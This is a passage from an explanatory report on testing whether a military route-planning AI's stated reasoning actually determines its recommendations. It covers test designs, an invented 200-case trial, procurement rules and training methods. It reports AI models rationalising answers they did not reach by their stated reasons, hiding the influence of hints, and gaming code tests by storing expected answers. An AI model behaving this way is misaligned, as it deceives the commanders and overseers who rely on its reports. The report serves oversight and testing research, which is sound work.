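and the share for the reasoning has the same form. A large prompt share suggests that the model is using the direct route. These measures require access to the model's weights. They also add up over tokens, so a long hazards entry could get a larger share than a short one just by being long. And a tiny change is not the same as an edit. Moving A's score slightly might have no effect on the recommendation, while moving it from 2 to 5 reverses it.

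Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models whose answers to science questions had changed when the prompt included a hint. According to a panel of AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. The necessity measure based on blocking ranked the models in the wrong order, and the corresponding measure of direct effect became erratic when a model was nearly certain of its answer.

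This is weak support, because a measure would order two models correctly half the time by chance. The standard of comparison, whether a model mentions a hint, also suits necessity poorly. It mainly tests completeness, and a model could admit to using a hint in a chain of thought that it didn't need. If Qwen3-8B could often reach its answer from the prompt alone, hiding its reasoning would make little difference, so the necessity measure may have been right about what it measured.

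The measures were more useful for guiding training. Jia and colleagues kept the usual reinforcement learning rewards but changed how the model learned from them. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to weight updates. Other versions block the answer's connections to the prompt during the update or disturb the prompt's internal representation.

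In one experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. Under the modified training, it mentioned them much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

The researchers then put the edited-field and fixed-field checks on one scale by changing the guess in either the prompt or the chain of thought and comparing how far the answer moved. With ordinary training, the answers became increasingly responsive to the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, they responded to the chain of thought about as much as to the prompt, or more.

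The training did not stop bad behaviour. Models that repaired computer code learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers, whichever method the researchers used, and passed only about a third of the hidden tests. CoT Gradient made the cheating visible in the chain of thought. In a third experiment, on mathematics, models trained without any hints followed wrong hints about as often under CoT Gradient as under ordinary training, but were far more likely to mention them under CoT Gradient. This kind of training might help a commander see that the colonel's preference had decided the route, but it might not reduce that preference's influence.

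### Asking for the opposite reasons

A quicker check needs no rule and no access to the model's internals. The tester tells the model that the recommendation is route C and has it complete the rest of the form from the same road reports. If the model now describes the landslide debris as passable and the bridge on route A as a serious weakness, and the new form reads as well as the original, the tester may suspect that the model will justify any route it is given.

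Models can write persuasive arguments both for and against the same answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had them make the best case for each side, "no matter what", and both kinds of argument swayed how plausible people and other models found the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) would therefore credit such a model with writing rationales but not with identifying where a decision came from.

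People also defend choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice, but sometimes presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. When Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases.

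Some of the objections depended on the model being able to see its earlier reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 1.5% of the time when its first answer included reasons and 51.7% when it had given only a label. Models were also more likely to accept the false choice when their original preference was weak. This matters for the route form because when two roads are nearly equal, there are good reasons for both.

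A model that can give equally good reasons for C may still have relied on its reasons for A when it chose A. Defending C is also a different task from filling in the original form, so what the model writes in defense of C may reveal little about how it completed that form.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that the same model can both invent reasons and report real ones. It asked models to choose secretly from ten options without writing the choice down. The models had not chosen anything at that point, and when they later named an option, their explanations fitted whichever one they named. But when the prompt supplied both a secret choice and the reason for it, the models gave that reason.

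The check works better if it doesn't tell the model which side to take. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered "no" to both a question and its reverse, changing their arguments to fit. Both answers can't be right, so in at least one case the arguments must have led to a wrong answer or been written to support one the model already favoured. The paper finds that the pattern fits a bias towards one answer better than it fits the models recalling different facts each time. A tester could similarly list the three roads in reverse order. If the model recommends whichever road comes first and rewrites the hazards to match, the recommendation is determining the hazards.

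The tester can also use the reversed form for a stricter test. The tester copies the hazards and scores that the model wrote in defence of C into a fresh form with the original road reports, removing every mention of the recommendation. If the model now recommends C, the entries can affect its decision. If it still recommends A when C has the lowest score, it is not following the rule.

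## How can a military decision-support system be tested for unused reasoning?

A test team learns more by running truncation, inserted-error and edited-field tests on the same cases, because each test leaves some results open to more than one explanation. If truncation doesn't change a recommendation, for example, the system may be ignoring its scores or the case may be easy. Editing a score can usually settle which explanation is right.

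### A procedure for the route form

The team starts with 200 convoy requests in which A, B and C are each the safest road about equally often. It runs the system 25 times on each request:

| Run | Times per case | What the system writes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the form normally | 1 | The whole form |
| Leave the reasoning fields blank | 10 | The route |
| Restore the completed form unchanged | 3 | The route |
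| Cut the form after a hazard, without changing it | 2 | The rest of the form |
| Put an error into that hazard and cut the form there | 2 | The rest of the form |
| Keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the reasoning | 3 | The route |
| Make a sham edit | 1 | The route |
| Edit the scores | 2 | The route |
| Show only the edited scores and the rule | 1 | The route |

That makes 5,000 runs, but in most of them the system writes a single letter.

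The runs with blank fields measure how difficult each case is. A case is clear if at least nine of the ten answers match the one on the completed form, close if no more than five match, and moderate otherwise. The team should measure difficulty on the system it is testing, because a case that is hard for one model may be easy for another, and in Jia and Mu's experiments difficulty for the particular model seemed to be what mattered.

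The unchanged forms show how much the recommendation varies by chance. The team needs a separate baseline for the inserted errors, because a system that rewrites half the form has more opportunities to reach a different answer than one that writes a single letter.

A sham edit has to look like a real one. Suppose the real edit raises A's score to 5 and adds a note that a flood has damaged the bridge since the reports came in. The sham edit should re-enter the original score of 2, reword the hazard and add a note that a clerk has tidied the entry. Without that note, the team couldn't tell whether the system had responded to the new score or just to a sign that the entry had been corrected.

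One of the two inserted errors should contradict the road reports, and the other should concern something the reports don't state, such as the bridge's weight limit. The size of a numerical error may not matter much. Jia and Mu tried three sizes, from adding 1 to a number to more than doubling it, and the share of errors that reached the answer varied by no more than four percentage points within a task. If the error is in a risk score, though, the team has to check whether it changes which road scores lowest.

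One score edit should give a different road the lowest score, and the other should change a score without changing the right recommendation. The last run, which gives the system only the scores and the rule, tests whether it can apply the rule at all.

If a military system uses several AI agents that pass work to one another, the team can edit one agent's output and rerun everything after it. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for auditing agents, replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point, so that the later steps can also change.

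The team should report results separately for each field and each level of difficulty, and list any forms it excludes. Jia and Mu kept 7,691 of 11,390 questions and dropped the rest mainly because their method had to start from a correct answer. They dropped a larger share of the hard questions than of the easy ones, and suspect that the hard questions they kept were disproportionately near the limit of the model's ability.

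### Reading the results together

| Result | Likely reading | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer survives truncation, an error the reports leave open, and a score edit, although the system can apply the rule | Idle | Repeat the score edit on closer cases |
| The answer survives the loss of any one hazard but not the loss of all of them | Redundant | Delete hazards in groups, along with the scores |
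| The answer survives truncation but follows score edits | Easy case: the system uses the scores but could manage without them | Compare with close cases |
| The answer survives an error, and the later text cites the reports against it | Self-corrected | Use an error the reports can't contradict |
| The answer doesn't follow the scores even when the system sees only the scores and the rule | Unable to apply the rule | Spell the rule out more fully |
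| The answer changes about as often after sham edits as after real ones | Unstable | Run the unchanged form more times |

These readings apply to groups of cases, since any of the patterns can appear once by chance. They can also differ between fields on the same form, so the team should edit the hazards as well and delete the scores each time so that the system has to write them again.

A program can score most of this by comparing one letter with another, but someone has to read the reasoning to identify self-correction. The two people who labelled Jia and Mu's sample always agreed on whether an error had carried through to the answer. Twelve of their 13 disagreements were about whether the model had corrected the error or bypassed it. Across all three categories, the AI judge matched their joint verdict in only 76% of cases. A pass mark should therefore depend on the system's recommendation,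 not on anyone's interpretation of its reasoning.

### An invented trial of 200 cases

Suppose the team has 230 completed forms and sets aside 30 on which the recommendation already contradicts the scores. On the other 200, the team edits the scores so that a different road has the lowest score, explains the correction in a note, and has the system recommend again. The follow rate is the share of these cases in which the recommendation switches to the road that now has the lowest score.

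| Cases | Number | Moves to implied route | Moves to another | Stays | Follow rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 8 | 3 | 69 | 10% (5–19%) |
| Moderate | 60 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 28% (19–41%) |
| Close | 60 | 33 | 4 | 23 | 55% (42–67%) |
| All | 200 | 58 | 10 | 132 | 29% (23–36%) |

The intervals allow for luck in which cases the team happened to draw. They use Wilson's formula, as Jia and Mu's do:

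( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.29 and n = 200, this gives 0.232 to 0.356.

Sham edits change 8 of the 200 recommendations, or 4%. If the same instability affected the real edits, it would also change about eight recommendations, and about four of those would match the implied route by chance. So instability explains few of the 58.

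The 68 recommendations that changed split 58 to 10 between the two other roads. If the edits had merely disrupted the system, the split would have been about even, so the new scores must have influenced some of the cases.

In the other 132 cases, the recommendation did not change. Suppose that when the system sees only the edited scores and the rule, it picks the right road in 126 of them. Then only about six of the failures could be explained by the system being unable to apply the rule. In the rest, it could work out the right road from the scores but kept the old one when it also saw the road reports, even though the note about the flood gave it little reason to.

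If a commander corrected a score on this system, the recommendation would match the corrected score less than a third of the time. In clear cases, where the original recommendation probably looked most trustworthy, it would match one time in ten.

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of cases. If 160 of the 200 cases had been close and the rest evenly divided, the same system would have scored about 48%. Leaving out the 30 contradictory forms also raises the figure. Under Somov and colleagues' measure of strong faithfulness, those forms would count as failures, and the score would be 58 out of 230, or 25%.

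### How many cases does a pass require?

A buyer might want the recommendation to follow a correction at least 95% of the time. Following 19 out of 20 corrections in a test is weak evidence of that, because a noticeably worse system could do as well by luck.

Suppose the true follow rate is exactly 95%. The chance of n successes in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. A system with a lower rate has an even smaller chance. So 59 successes without a failure are the fewest that support a follow rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If the buyer allows some failures, the test needs more cases:

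| Failures allowed | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Good systems would often fail the shortest test. A system with a true follow rate of 99% would pass all 59 cases only 55% of the time. A test of 200 cases could allow four failures, and the same system would pass it about 95% of the time, so a supplier confident in its product should prefer the longer test.

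The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine edits to the same three forms would reveal little about other forms, so the team should make one scored edit per case. The result also applies only to cases like those tested. If every request came from the dry season, the buyer would have no such assurance about monsoon convoys.

The buyer can turn all this into an acceptance requirement:

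> When an authorised user changes the risk scores so that the written rule implies a different route, the system shall recommend that route. The buyer will test this on withheld cases, making one edit per case, with the road reports visible and the hidden reasoning setting the same as in normal use. The buyer will fix the number of cases in advance, with at least 59 at each level of difficulty. At each level, the results must show with 95% confidence that the system follows at least 95% of edits. Sham edits must leave the recommendation unchanged to the same standard. A missing or invalid recommendation counts as a failure.

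Fixing the number of cases in advance matters because a supplier whose system failed once in 59 cases could otherwise ask for 34 more and hope it passed them all. Each extra attempt gives a poor system another chance to pass. The system in the invented trial would fail on both counts, since its eight changes after sham edits also exceed the four that a 200-case test allows.

The requirement covers only the link between the scores and the recommendation, so the buyer needs separate tests for the scores and for fields without a rule, such as the assumptions.

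By contrast, the system in the trial would meet a requirement such as "the system shall explain its reasoning" on all 230 forms, because every form has sensible text in the right fields. A commander who found that corrections had no effect could not point to any term the supplier had broken. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) urges test teams to make sure that requirements can be tested in practice, with a workable test programme, and not only in principle. To meet that standard, "explain its reasoning" would need much more detail.

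### What do official documents ask for?

US rules on operational testing treat explanation mainly as something that helps the user. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets Department of Defense procedures for testing AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions, tells testers to evaluate interpretability, defined as the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions. Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does. An officer could find a system's list of hazards easy to interpret even if the list had no influence on the system's choice of road.

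The manual mentions methods that change a system's inputs, such as fuzz testing, which feeds software random or unexpected data. But its procedures don't include changing a system's stated reasoning to see whether the decision changes. They also exclude generative AI, the category that includes language models, until test methods for it mature. The guidebook likewise leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI to later editions.

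The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not require explanations, but it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A buyer could reasonably argue that a system fails this requirement if correcting a score has no effect. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until the autumn of 2026, to submit standardised test methods for review. A causal test would be an obvious one to include. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that a standard's value depends on how well compliance can be verified.

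The document that comes closest to requiring reasoning fields is a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the US government can use. GSA circulated the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. If a system uses reasoning, retrieval or agents, the clause would require it to summarise the steps between input and output, including its decision points, and to identify its sources, with links and relevant excerpts. The links would help an officer check the facts. But a system could write the summary after reaching its answer, and the clause includes no test of whether the summarised steps produced that answer.

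GSA proposed a revised clause in June, limited to language models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists what changed and what stayed the same, and neither list includes the duty to summarise steps. The government kept its right to run its own automated tests on the system. In the March draft, these tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chose. A buyer could use a right that broad to run the 200-case trial, though the clause doesn't require one.

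In Britain, the main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. According to *Principles into Practice*, it emphasises transparency, explainability and interpretability in design, so that operators can understand and predict what a system will do. In October 2025, a minister confirmed in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), that AI bought from outside suppliers must meet the same standards. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's guidance for industry treats assurance as a repeating cycle and includes system cards, which record a system's risks and setting. These cards could also include follow rates for each field.

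Testing how well operators predict a system can help show whether it uses its stated reasoning, but only if the operators make corrections during the test. If they correct a score and expect the route to change, but it doesn't, they have predicted wrongly. Operators who only watch the system fill in forms might predict what it will recommend very well, even if the scores don't affect the recommendations.

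### Why the supplier shouldn't see the cases

A supplier that knows the test can train a system to pass it. Somov and colleagues trained models to follow edited fields, which made Qwen3-8B follow edits more often in chemistry grading but not in fact-checking. Similarly, a system trained on thousands of route forms with edited scores could pass the test and still ignore corrections to a fuel estimate.

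Such training is legitimate, since the buyer wants a system that follows corrections. But the system may learn something narrower, such as switching roads whenever a note about flood damage appears. The sham edits would reveal this only if their notes were similar enough to those in the real edits.

Withheld cases should therefore differ from the published examples in more than road names. The team can change the wording of the notes, edit fields other than those edited in the examples, or reverse the scale on some forms so that 5 is safest. On the reversed forms, a system that has learned to pick the smallest number will recommend the most dangerous road.

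The Department of Defense's manual already applies this principle to ordinary performance tests. It requires independent test data that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions, and stays hidden from the developers. GSA's clause would similarly let the government keep its tests secret.

Test cases are harder to keep secret when the system runs on the supplier's computers, because the cases have to pass through them. GSA's March draft addresses this by treating tests as government data, which suppliers may not use for training. A careful buyer would also retire cases after one or two rounds of testing.

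### What access does the team need?

Most importantly, the team must be able to give the system a form filled in up to the decision field and have it continue from there. Somov and colleagues studied open-weight models partly because most closed models don't allow this. The team can paste the form into a new request with any system, but this is a weaker test.

The team also needs control over hidden reasoning, which may still contain the old scores after a visible edit. It should test each edit once with the hidden text removed and once in the normal setting, where the system can reason again after the correction. The normal setting matters more for deciding whether to accept the system, since commanders will use it that way, while the run without hidden text helps to explain a failure.

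Finally, the model must stay the same during and after the test. A supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name, so a follow rate measured in March may be wrong by June. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA's proposal would require 30 days' notice of planned material changes. In its questions about foreign control, GSA also asked for comments on model changes that could covertly affect outputs or decisions.

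The team needs time with the new version as well as notice. The March draft asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to offer access to a successor model at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one for a major version, and at least 15 days before for a minor one. That should be long enough to repeat a trial of 5,000 mostly short runs if the cases are ready.

None of these tests requires the model's weights. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to seek access to models' trained parameters, while GSA's June proposal says that contractors need not disclose them. A supplier could keep its weights private and still give the team everything it needs through a test interface.

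### If the supplier refuses

If a commander can change a score on the screen and request a new recommendation, the team can test the system by doing the same 200 times. This measures how often a correction works, which is what the commander most needs to know. A failure will be hard to diagnose, though, because the team won't know what happens between the request and the new recommendation.

If the product has no such button, the team can still change the input. It can add a bomb to the road reports, or delete the remark that the colonel likes route A, and compare the new forms with the old ones. If the hazards and scores change but the recommendation doesn't, the decision on those forms contradicts the stated grounds. If everything changes together, the result is ambiguous, because the bomb report may have affected the scores and the recommendation separately.

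A supplier that won't open its interface may agree to run the tests itself while government staff watch. The staff should bring sealed cases, choose the edits on the day and keep the full outputs. They would have to trust that the supplier is testing the version it sells, but they could partly check this by running some ordinary requests on both the tested version and the one sold.

If the supplier refuses even that, the buyer can still judge the system on the accuracy of its recommendations but shouldn't give the supplier credit for the reasoning fields. The contract file should record that nobody has tested whether the recommendations depend on those fields.

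## Which changes to the form, the workflow or the training make the reasons count?

A supplier whose system fails the 200-case trial can split the work into stages, redesign the form or retrain the model. Splitting the work is the surest way to stop the system from going straight from the road reports to a recommendation, because the stage that makes the recommendation doesn't receive the reports.

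### Deciding from the form alone

In a two-stage workflow, the first stage reads the reports and fills in the hazards and scores. The second stage receives only those fields and the rule, and recommends a road. Somov and colleagues used programs as this kind of second stage, to turn a checklist into a grade. A language model can replace the program where no fixed rule exists, as with the assumptions field.

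Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained small models to read a question, write 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, and then answer from the reasoning alone. A comparison version could still see the question when it answered.

| Questions | Accuracy, question visible | Accuracy, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.7% | 55.5% |
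| Grade-school mathematics | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Short word problems | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| School science | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Average | 70.2% | 66.6% |

The average loss was under four points, but the loss on general knowledge was 13. A route form might lose less, since the second stage would still have the rule and the names of the roads. But the second stage would lack whatever the first stage left out. If the reports mention that route A closes at noon and no field covers closing times, the second stage can't allow for the closure. It also can't detect that a score contradicts the reports.

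The answers did depend more on the reasoning. When the researchers deleted or garbled parts of it, the version that saw only the reasoning lost 8.9 points more accuracy on average than the comparison version. Some difference was inevitable, because a model that can't see the question can answer only from the reasoning.

The first stage can still slant the fields. It may choose route A while reading the reports and then give A a 2 to match, so that the second stage, by following the scores, only repeats that choice. Viteri and colleagues accept that their model could have worked out an answer first and written the reasoning afterwards, but they consider this unlikely, partly because a model can't solve a hard problem just by reading it. That argument is good for sums of 15 numbers but weak when one of three roads is obviously the safest, because a model could make that choice just by reading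 the reports.

A designer can make slanting harder by keeping the colonel's remark out of the first stage's input, or by having the model score each road in a separate request. The software should also delete any sentence such as "A looks best" from the fields, because the second stage may copy it. These precautions are untested on forms of this kind.

A quick test can indicate whether the fields contain enough for a second stage to work with. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) removed the answer from a model's reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. If the two answers agree, the reasoning was probably sufficient. Staff could run the same test with the road reports and 50 old forms before changing any software.

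### Locking the evidence before the verdict

In a milder version, the model can still see the input, but it must write its evidence first and cannot add more later. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on five small language models acting as judges. Each judge compared two summaries of a document and chose the better one or declared a tie. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

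The researchers then labelled one summary as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older kind of program. They ran the judges with no labels, with the assigned labels, with the labels swapped and with a meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then saw the corrected labels and decided again. The summaries stayed the same throughout, so a good judge would not have changed its verdict. The researchers also compared the explanations by computer to see whether the wording had shifted towards the label even where the verdict had not.

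They compared three ways of judging. The plain judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third wrote notes on each of those criteria, quoting the passages that supported them, without giving a verdict. It then scored both summaries from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and added up the scores to reach a verdict.

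| Way of judging | Changed verdict after the labels were corrected | Declared a tie without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 76–85% | 0% |
| Criteria named | 76–82% | 71–84% |
| Evidence locked | 5–22% | 82–94% |

The locked judges changed their verdicts far less often. They nearly always declared ties, which left few verdicts to change, but that can't be the whole explanation. The judges with named criteria also declared mostly ties without labels, yet their tie rate fell to between 8% and 22% once they saw the assigned labels, while the locked judges' rate hardly changed. Locking also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The locked judges' explanations echoed the padding in 15% to 26% of cases, compared with 30% to 55% for plain judges and 48% to 70% for judges with named criteria.

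The size of the benefit is uncertain. None of the five conditions had a judge reconsider with the labels unchanged, so some verdicts may have changed because the judge was asked twice. Two of the plain judges chose the first summary all 1,000 times with the assigned labels and again with the swapped ones, which is hard to reconcile with labels driving their choices. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also tested near-identical summaries, which are a poor guide to cases where one road really is safer.

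The lock was also only an instruction. The labels and summaries stayed in the prompt, so the judge could slant its notes towards a label or ignore the notes when scoring. On the route form, the software could enforce the lock by saving the hazards and sending only those to the scoring step, which would make the form a two-stage workflow.

The judges with named criteria did worse than the plain ones in several tests, possibly because they never assessed the criteria in writing before choosing. Their prompt listed the four criteria, but the output format had only two fields, the verdict and then the explanation. A designer who wants reasons first should add a field for them before the decision, because mentioning them in the instructions may not be enough.

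### Redesigning the route form

Putting the reasons before the recommendation is the only change that needs no experiment. This order allows the recommendation to depend on the reasons but doesn't ensure that it will. The other common advice has weaker support.

Fields should be specific to the case. An entry such as "standard hazards apply" would fit any convoy, so it can't help choose a road for this one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that reasoning with concrete steps and worked calculations tended to affect the answer more than general plans did. In a task that involved mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, the model wrote out the grid after each operation when its reasoning mattered, and mostly restated the instructions when its reasoning had little effect. This is only a correlation, so demanding detail may produce longer entries that the model still doesn't use, just as telling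 DeepSeek-V3.2 to justify each step barely changed how much its answers depended on the steps.

The evidence for using fewer fields is mixed in the same way. Long forms can lower a weaker model's accuracy, as Fan found. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) replaced models' reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems with reasoning for a different problem. For Llama 3 70B, this lowered accuracy by 67 points on two-step problems and by 38 points on six-step problems. The models might have relied less on longer reasoning, but the longer problems were also harder, and a model that already gets many of them wrong has less accuracy to lose. The paper did not compare a long form with a short one on the same problems.

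A form could also state which finding would reverse the recommendation. If the model has to name it before recommending a road, though, the entry will give away the choice. It is better to ask what would change each road's score:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence, route A | Tuesday's patrol crossed the narrow bridge; no attacks in the past month |
| Score, route A | 2 |
| What would raise this score to 5 | Damage to the bridge |
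| The same three fields for routes B and C | … |
| Recommendation | A |

This field is useful mainly because a tester can check it by adding a damaged bridge to the reports, running the form again, and seeing whether A's score rises and the recommendation moves to C. Without that check, the field is just another place for the model to write plausible text. No experiment described here has tested whether adding the field makes a recommendation depend on the evidence, but a related one is mildly encouraging. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, told a model that someone would use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. This made the reasoning more useful for predicting that answer, though training the model worked much better.

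### Training the answer to follow the reasons

Ordinary training doesn't reliably make a model's reasons count. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding correct answers. They measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short at each point. On 19 tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. Where the trained model's reasoning had little effect on its answer and contained too little information for an outside reader, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

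Paul and colleagues made an early attempt to fix the problem in 2024 with FRODO, which combines two small models. The first learned to write reasoning and to prefer correct reasoning to misleading reasoning. The second learned to answer from the question and the reasoning together. Its training included misleading reasoning paired with the wrong answers it implied, so the model had to answer the same question differently when the reasoning changed. On one set of yes-or-no questions, misleading reasoning lowered FRODO's accuracy by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for a model with ordinary training. FRODO was also more accurate with normal reasoning. But the second model still saw the question, so it could still answer without using the reasoning.

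Training on example reasoning can also help. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues took eight tasks on which the model's reasoning had almost no effect. They first trained the model to imitate explanations by a stronger model, o3-mini, and then trained it further. With 64 explanations, the further training produced reasoning that had much more effect, and accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50%. A supplier could try the same with a few dozen route forms filled in by experienced planners.

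### Why rewarding a test can spoil it

A more direct approach is to reward the model whenever its answer passes a test of whether it depends on the stated reasons. But a model can earn this reward without using its reasons any better. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used several such rewards to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on two kinds of puzzle, then tested it on five unfamiliar kinds.

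| Reward added to the one for correct answers | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Admitted using a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer changes when reasoning is cut | 350 | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Answer probability changes when reasoning is cut | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer changes when an error goes in | 754 | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Answer is less likely when steps are scrambled (CRoS) | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% |

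The rewards based on truncation produced short, uninformative reasoning. Only 27% to 30% of the chains derived the answer explicitly, compared with 74% under CRoS. A model that writes little of use before it answers is partly guessing, and a guess is likely to change no matter where the tester cuts the text. On the route form, a model would earn the reward by listing vague hazards and then making a choice that changes easily.

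The reward for responding to errors had a different side effect, which was to discourage the model from checking its work. A model that catches an inserted error and keeps its answer earns less reward than one that continues from the error. The share of chains containing words such as "wait" or "actually", a rough sign of self-correction, fell from 18% to 12%. In a number game, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

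CRoS scrambles the order of the steps and leaves their wording alone. A copy of the model from before training then calculates how likely the original answer is with the steps in order and out of order:

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) Σ ℓ(s̃ⱼ),

where s is the original reasoning, s̃ⱼ is one of M scrambled versions, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The researchers used two scrambled versions and rewarded only correct answers, ranking them by F. If a model works out that there are nine eggs and then that nine eggs cost $18, the second step makes less sense before the first, so scrambling should make $18 less likely.

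The gain in accuracy is smaller than the table suggests. With five times as many test puzzles, CRoS scored 44.9%, compared with 43.6% for the reward for correct answers alone. The truncation rewards also did better in some tests. When the researchers trained on only one of the two puzzles, the reward based on answer probability beat the ordinary reward by four points. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, who introduced that reward, also found that it kept accuracy about level while making the reasoning more informative. The collapse into short reasoning may therefore not happen every time, but a supplier should check for it.

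CRoS would also need changing before it could work on a form. The three risk scores mean the same in any order, so scrambling them should not change the recommendation, and a system could get no reward even if its scores fully determined its choice. A supplier could instead reward the system when its recommendation follows edited scores. The supplier would then need to check the result with other kinds of tests, withheld from training.

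In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-14B for admitting that it had used a hint. On one set of hard problems, admissions rose from 56.7% to 71.2%, more than under any other method they tried, while accuracy fell from 31.3% to 26.1%. Because the reward and the test were the same, the higher admission rate was no longer independent evidence that the model's other reasons could be trusted.

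### Training a model to admit what moved it

Hase and Potts reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do in a different case. They add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question and run the model with and without it. A second model reads the reasoning produced with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, and then trains on the rewritten text.

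The reader has to catch the answers that a cue changed without raising false alarms about the rest. Hase and Potts combine the two in one score:

score = √( share of changed answers caught × share of unchanged answers cleared ).

Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the share of changed answers that the reader caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On another model, Qwen3-235B, the best prompt tested scored 25 points lower than training. Training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

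In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's doughnut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still answered no. A route form from such a system might state that route A has the worse score and that the colonel prefers it, and then recommend route A. The commander would at least know why the system chose it. But the method rewards disclosure, so the scores could still have no effect on the recommendation.

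The gains were narrow in other ways too. When the changed question was a more general variation, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, predictions improved by only about two points. On two of the four sets, that improvement came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to these variations, and it did little for cues that argue against an option, where the score rose from 53% to 57%. A system trained this way might mention that the colonel likes route A but leave out a remark that route C is a bad road.

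### When following the form is the danger

Suppose a clerk mistypes route B's score as 1 instead of 4, or an intruder changes it. A system that follows its fields will send the convoy down route B, where there were two recent bombs, while a system that ignores them will still recommend A. Ignoring the fields is the worse fault in general, because correcting them doesn't change the recommendation, but in this case it is safer.

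When Viteri and colleagues damaged their model's reasoning, its accuracy on school science fell 25 points more than that of a version that could see the question. The larger drop is evidence that the model depended on its reasoning, but it is also a drawback. The other version could recover by using the question directly, and the same kind of direct access to the input lets a system ignore a commander.

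CRoS had a related drawback. After training, the model adopted wrong answers suggested by hints 21.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% before any training and 13.9% after training with only the reward for correct answers. It was also less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning will also carry mistakes from it into the answer, and that this may be unavoidable. The hints were in the question, not the reasoning, so this explanation applies to them only indirectly, but relying more on its reasoning did not make this model harder to mislead.

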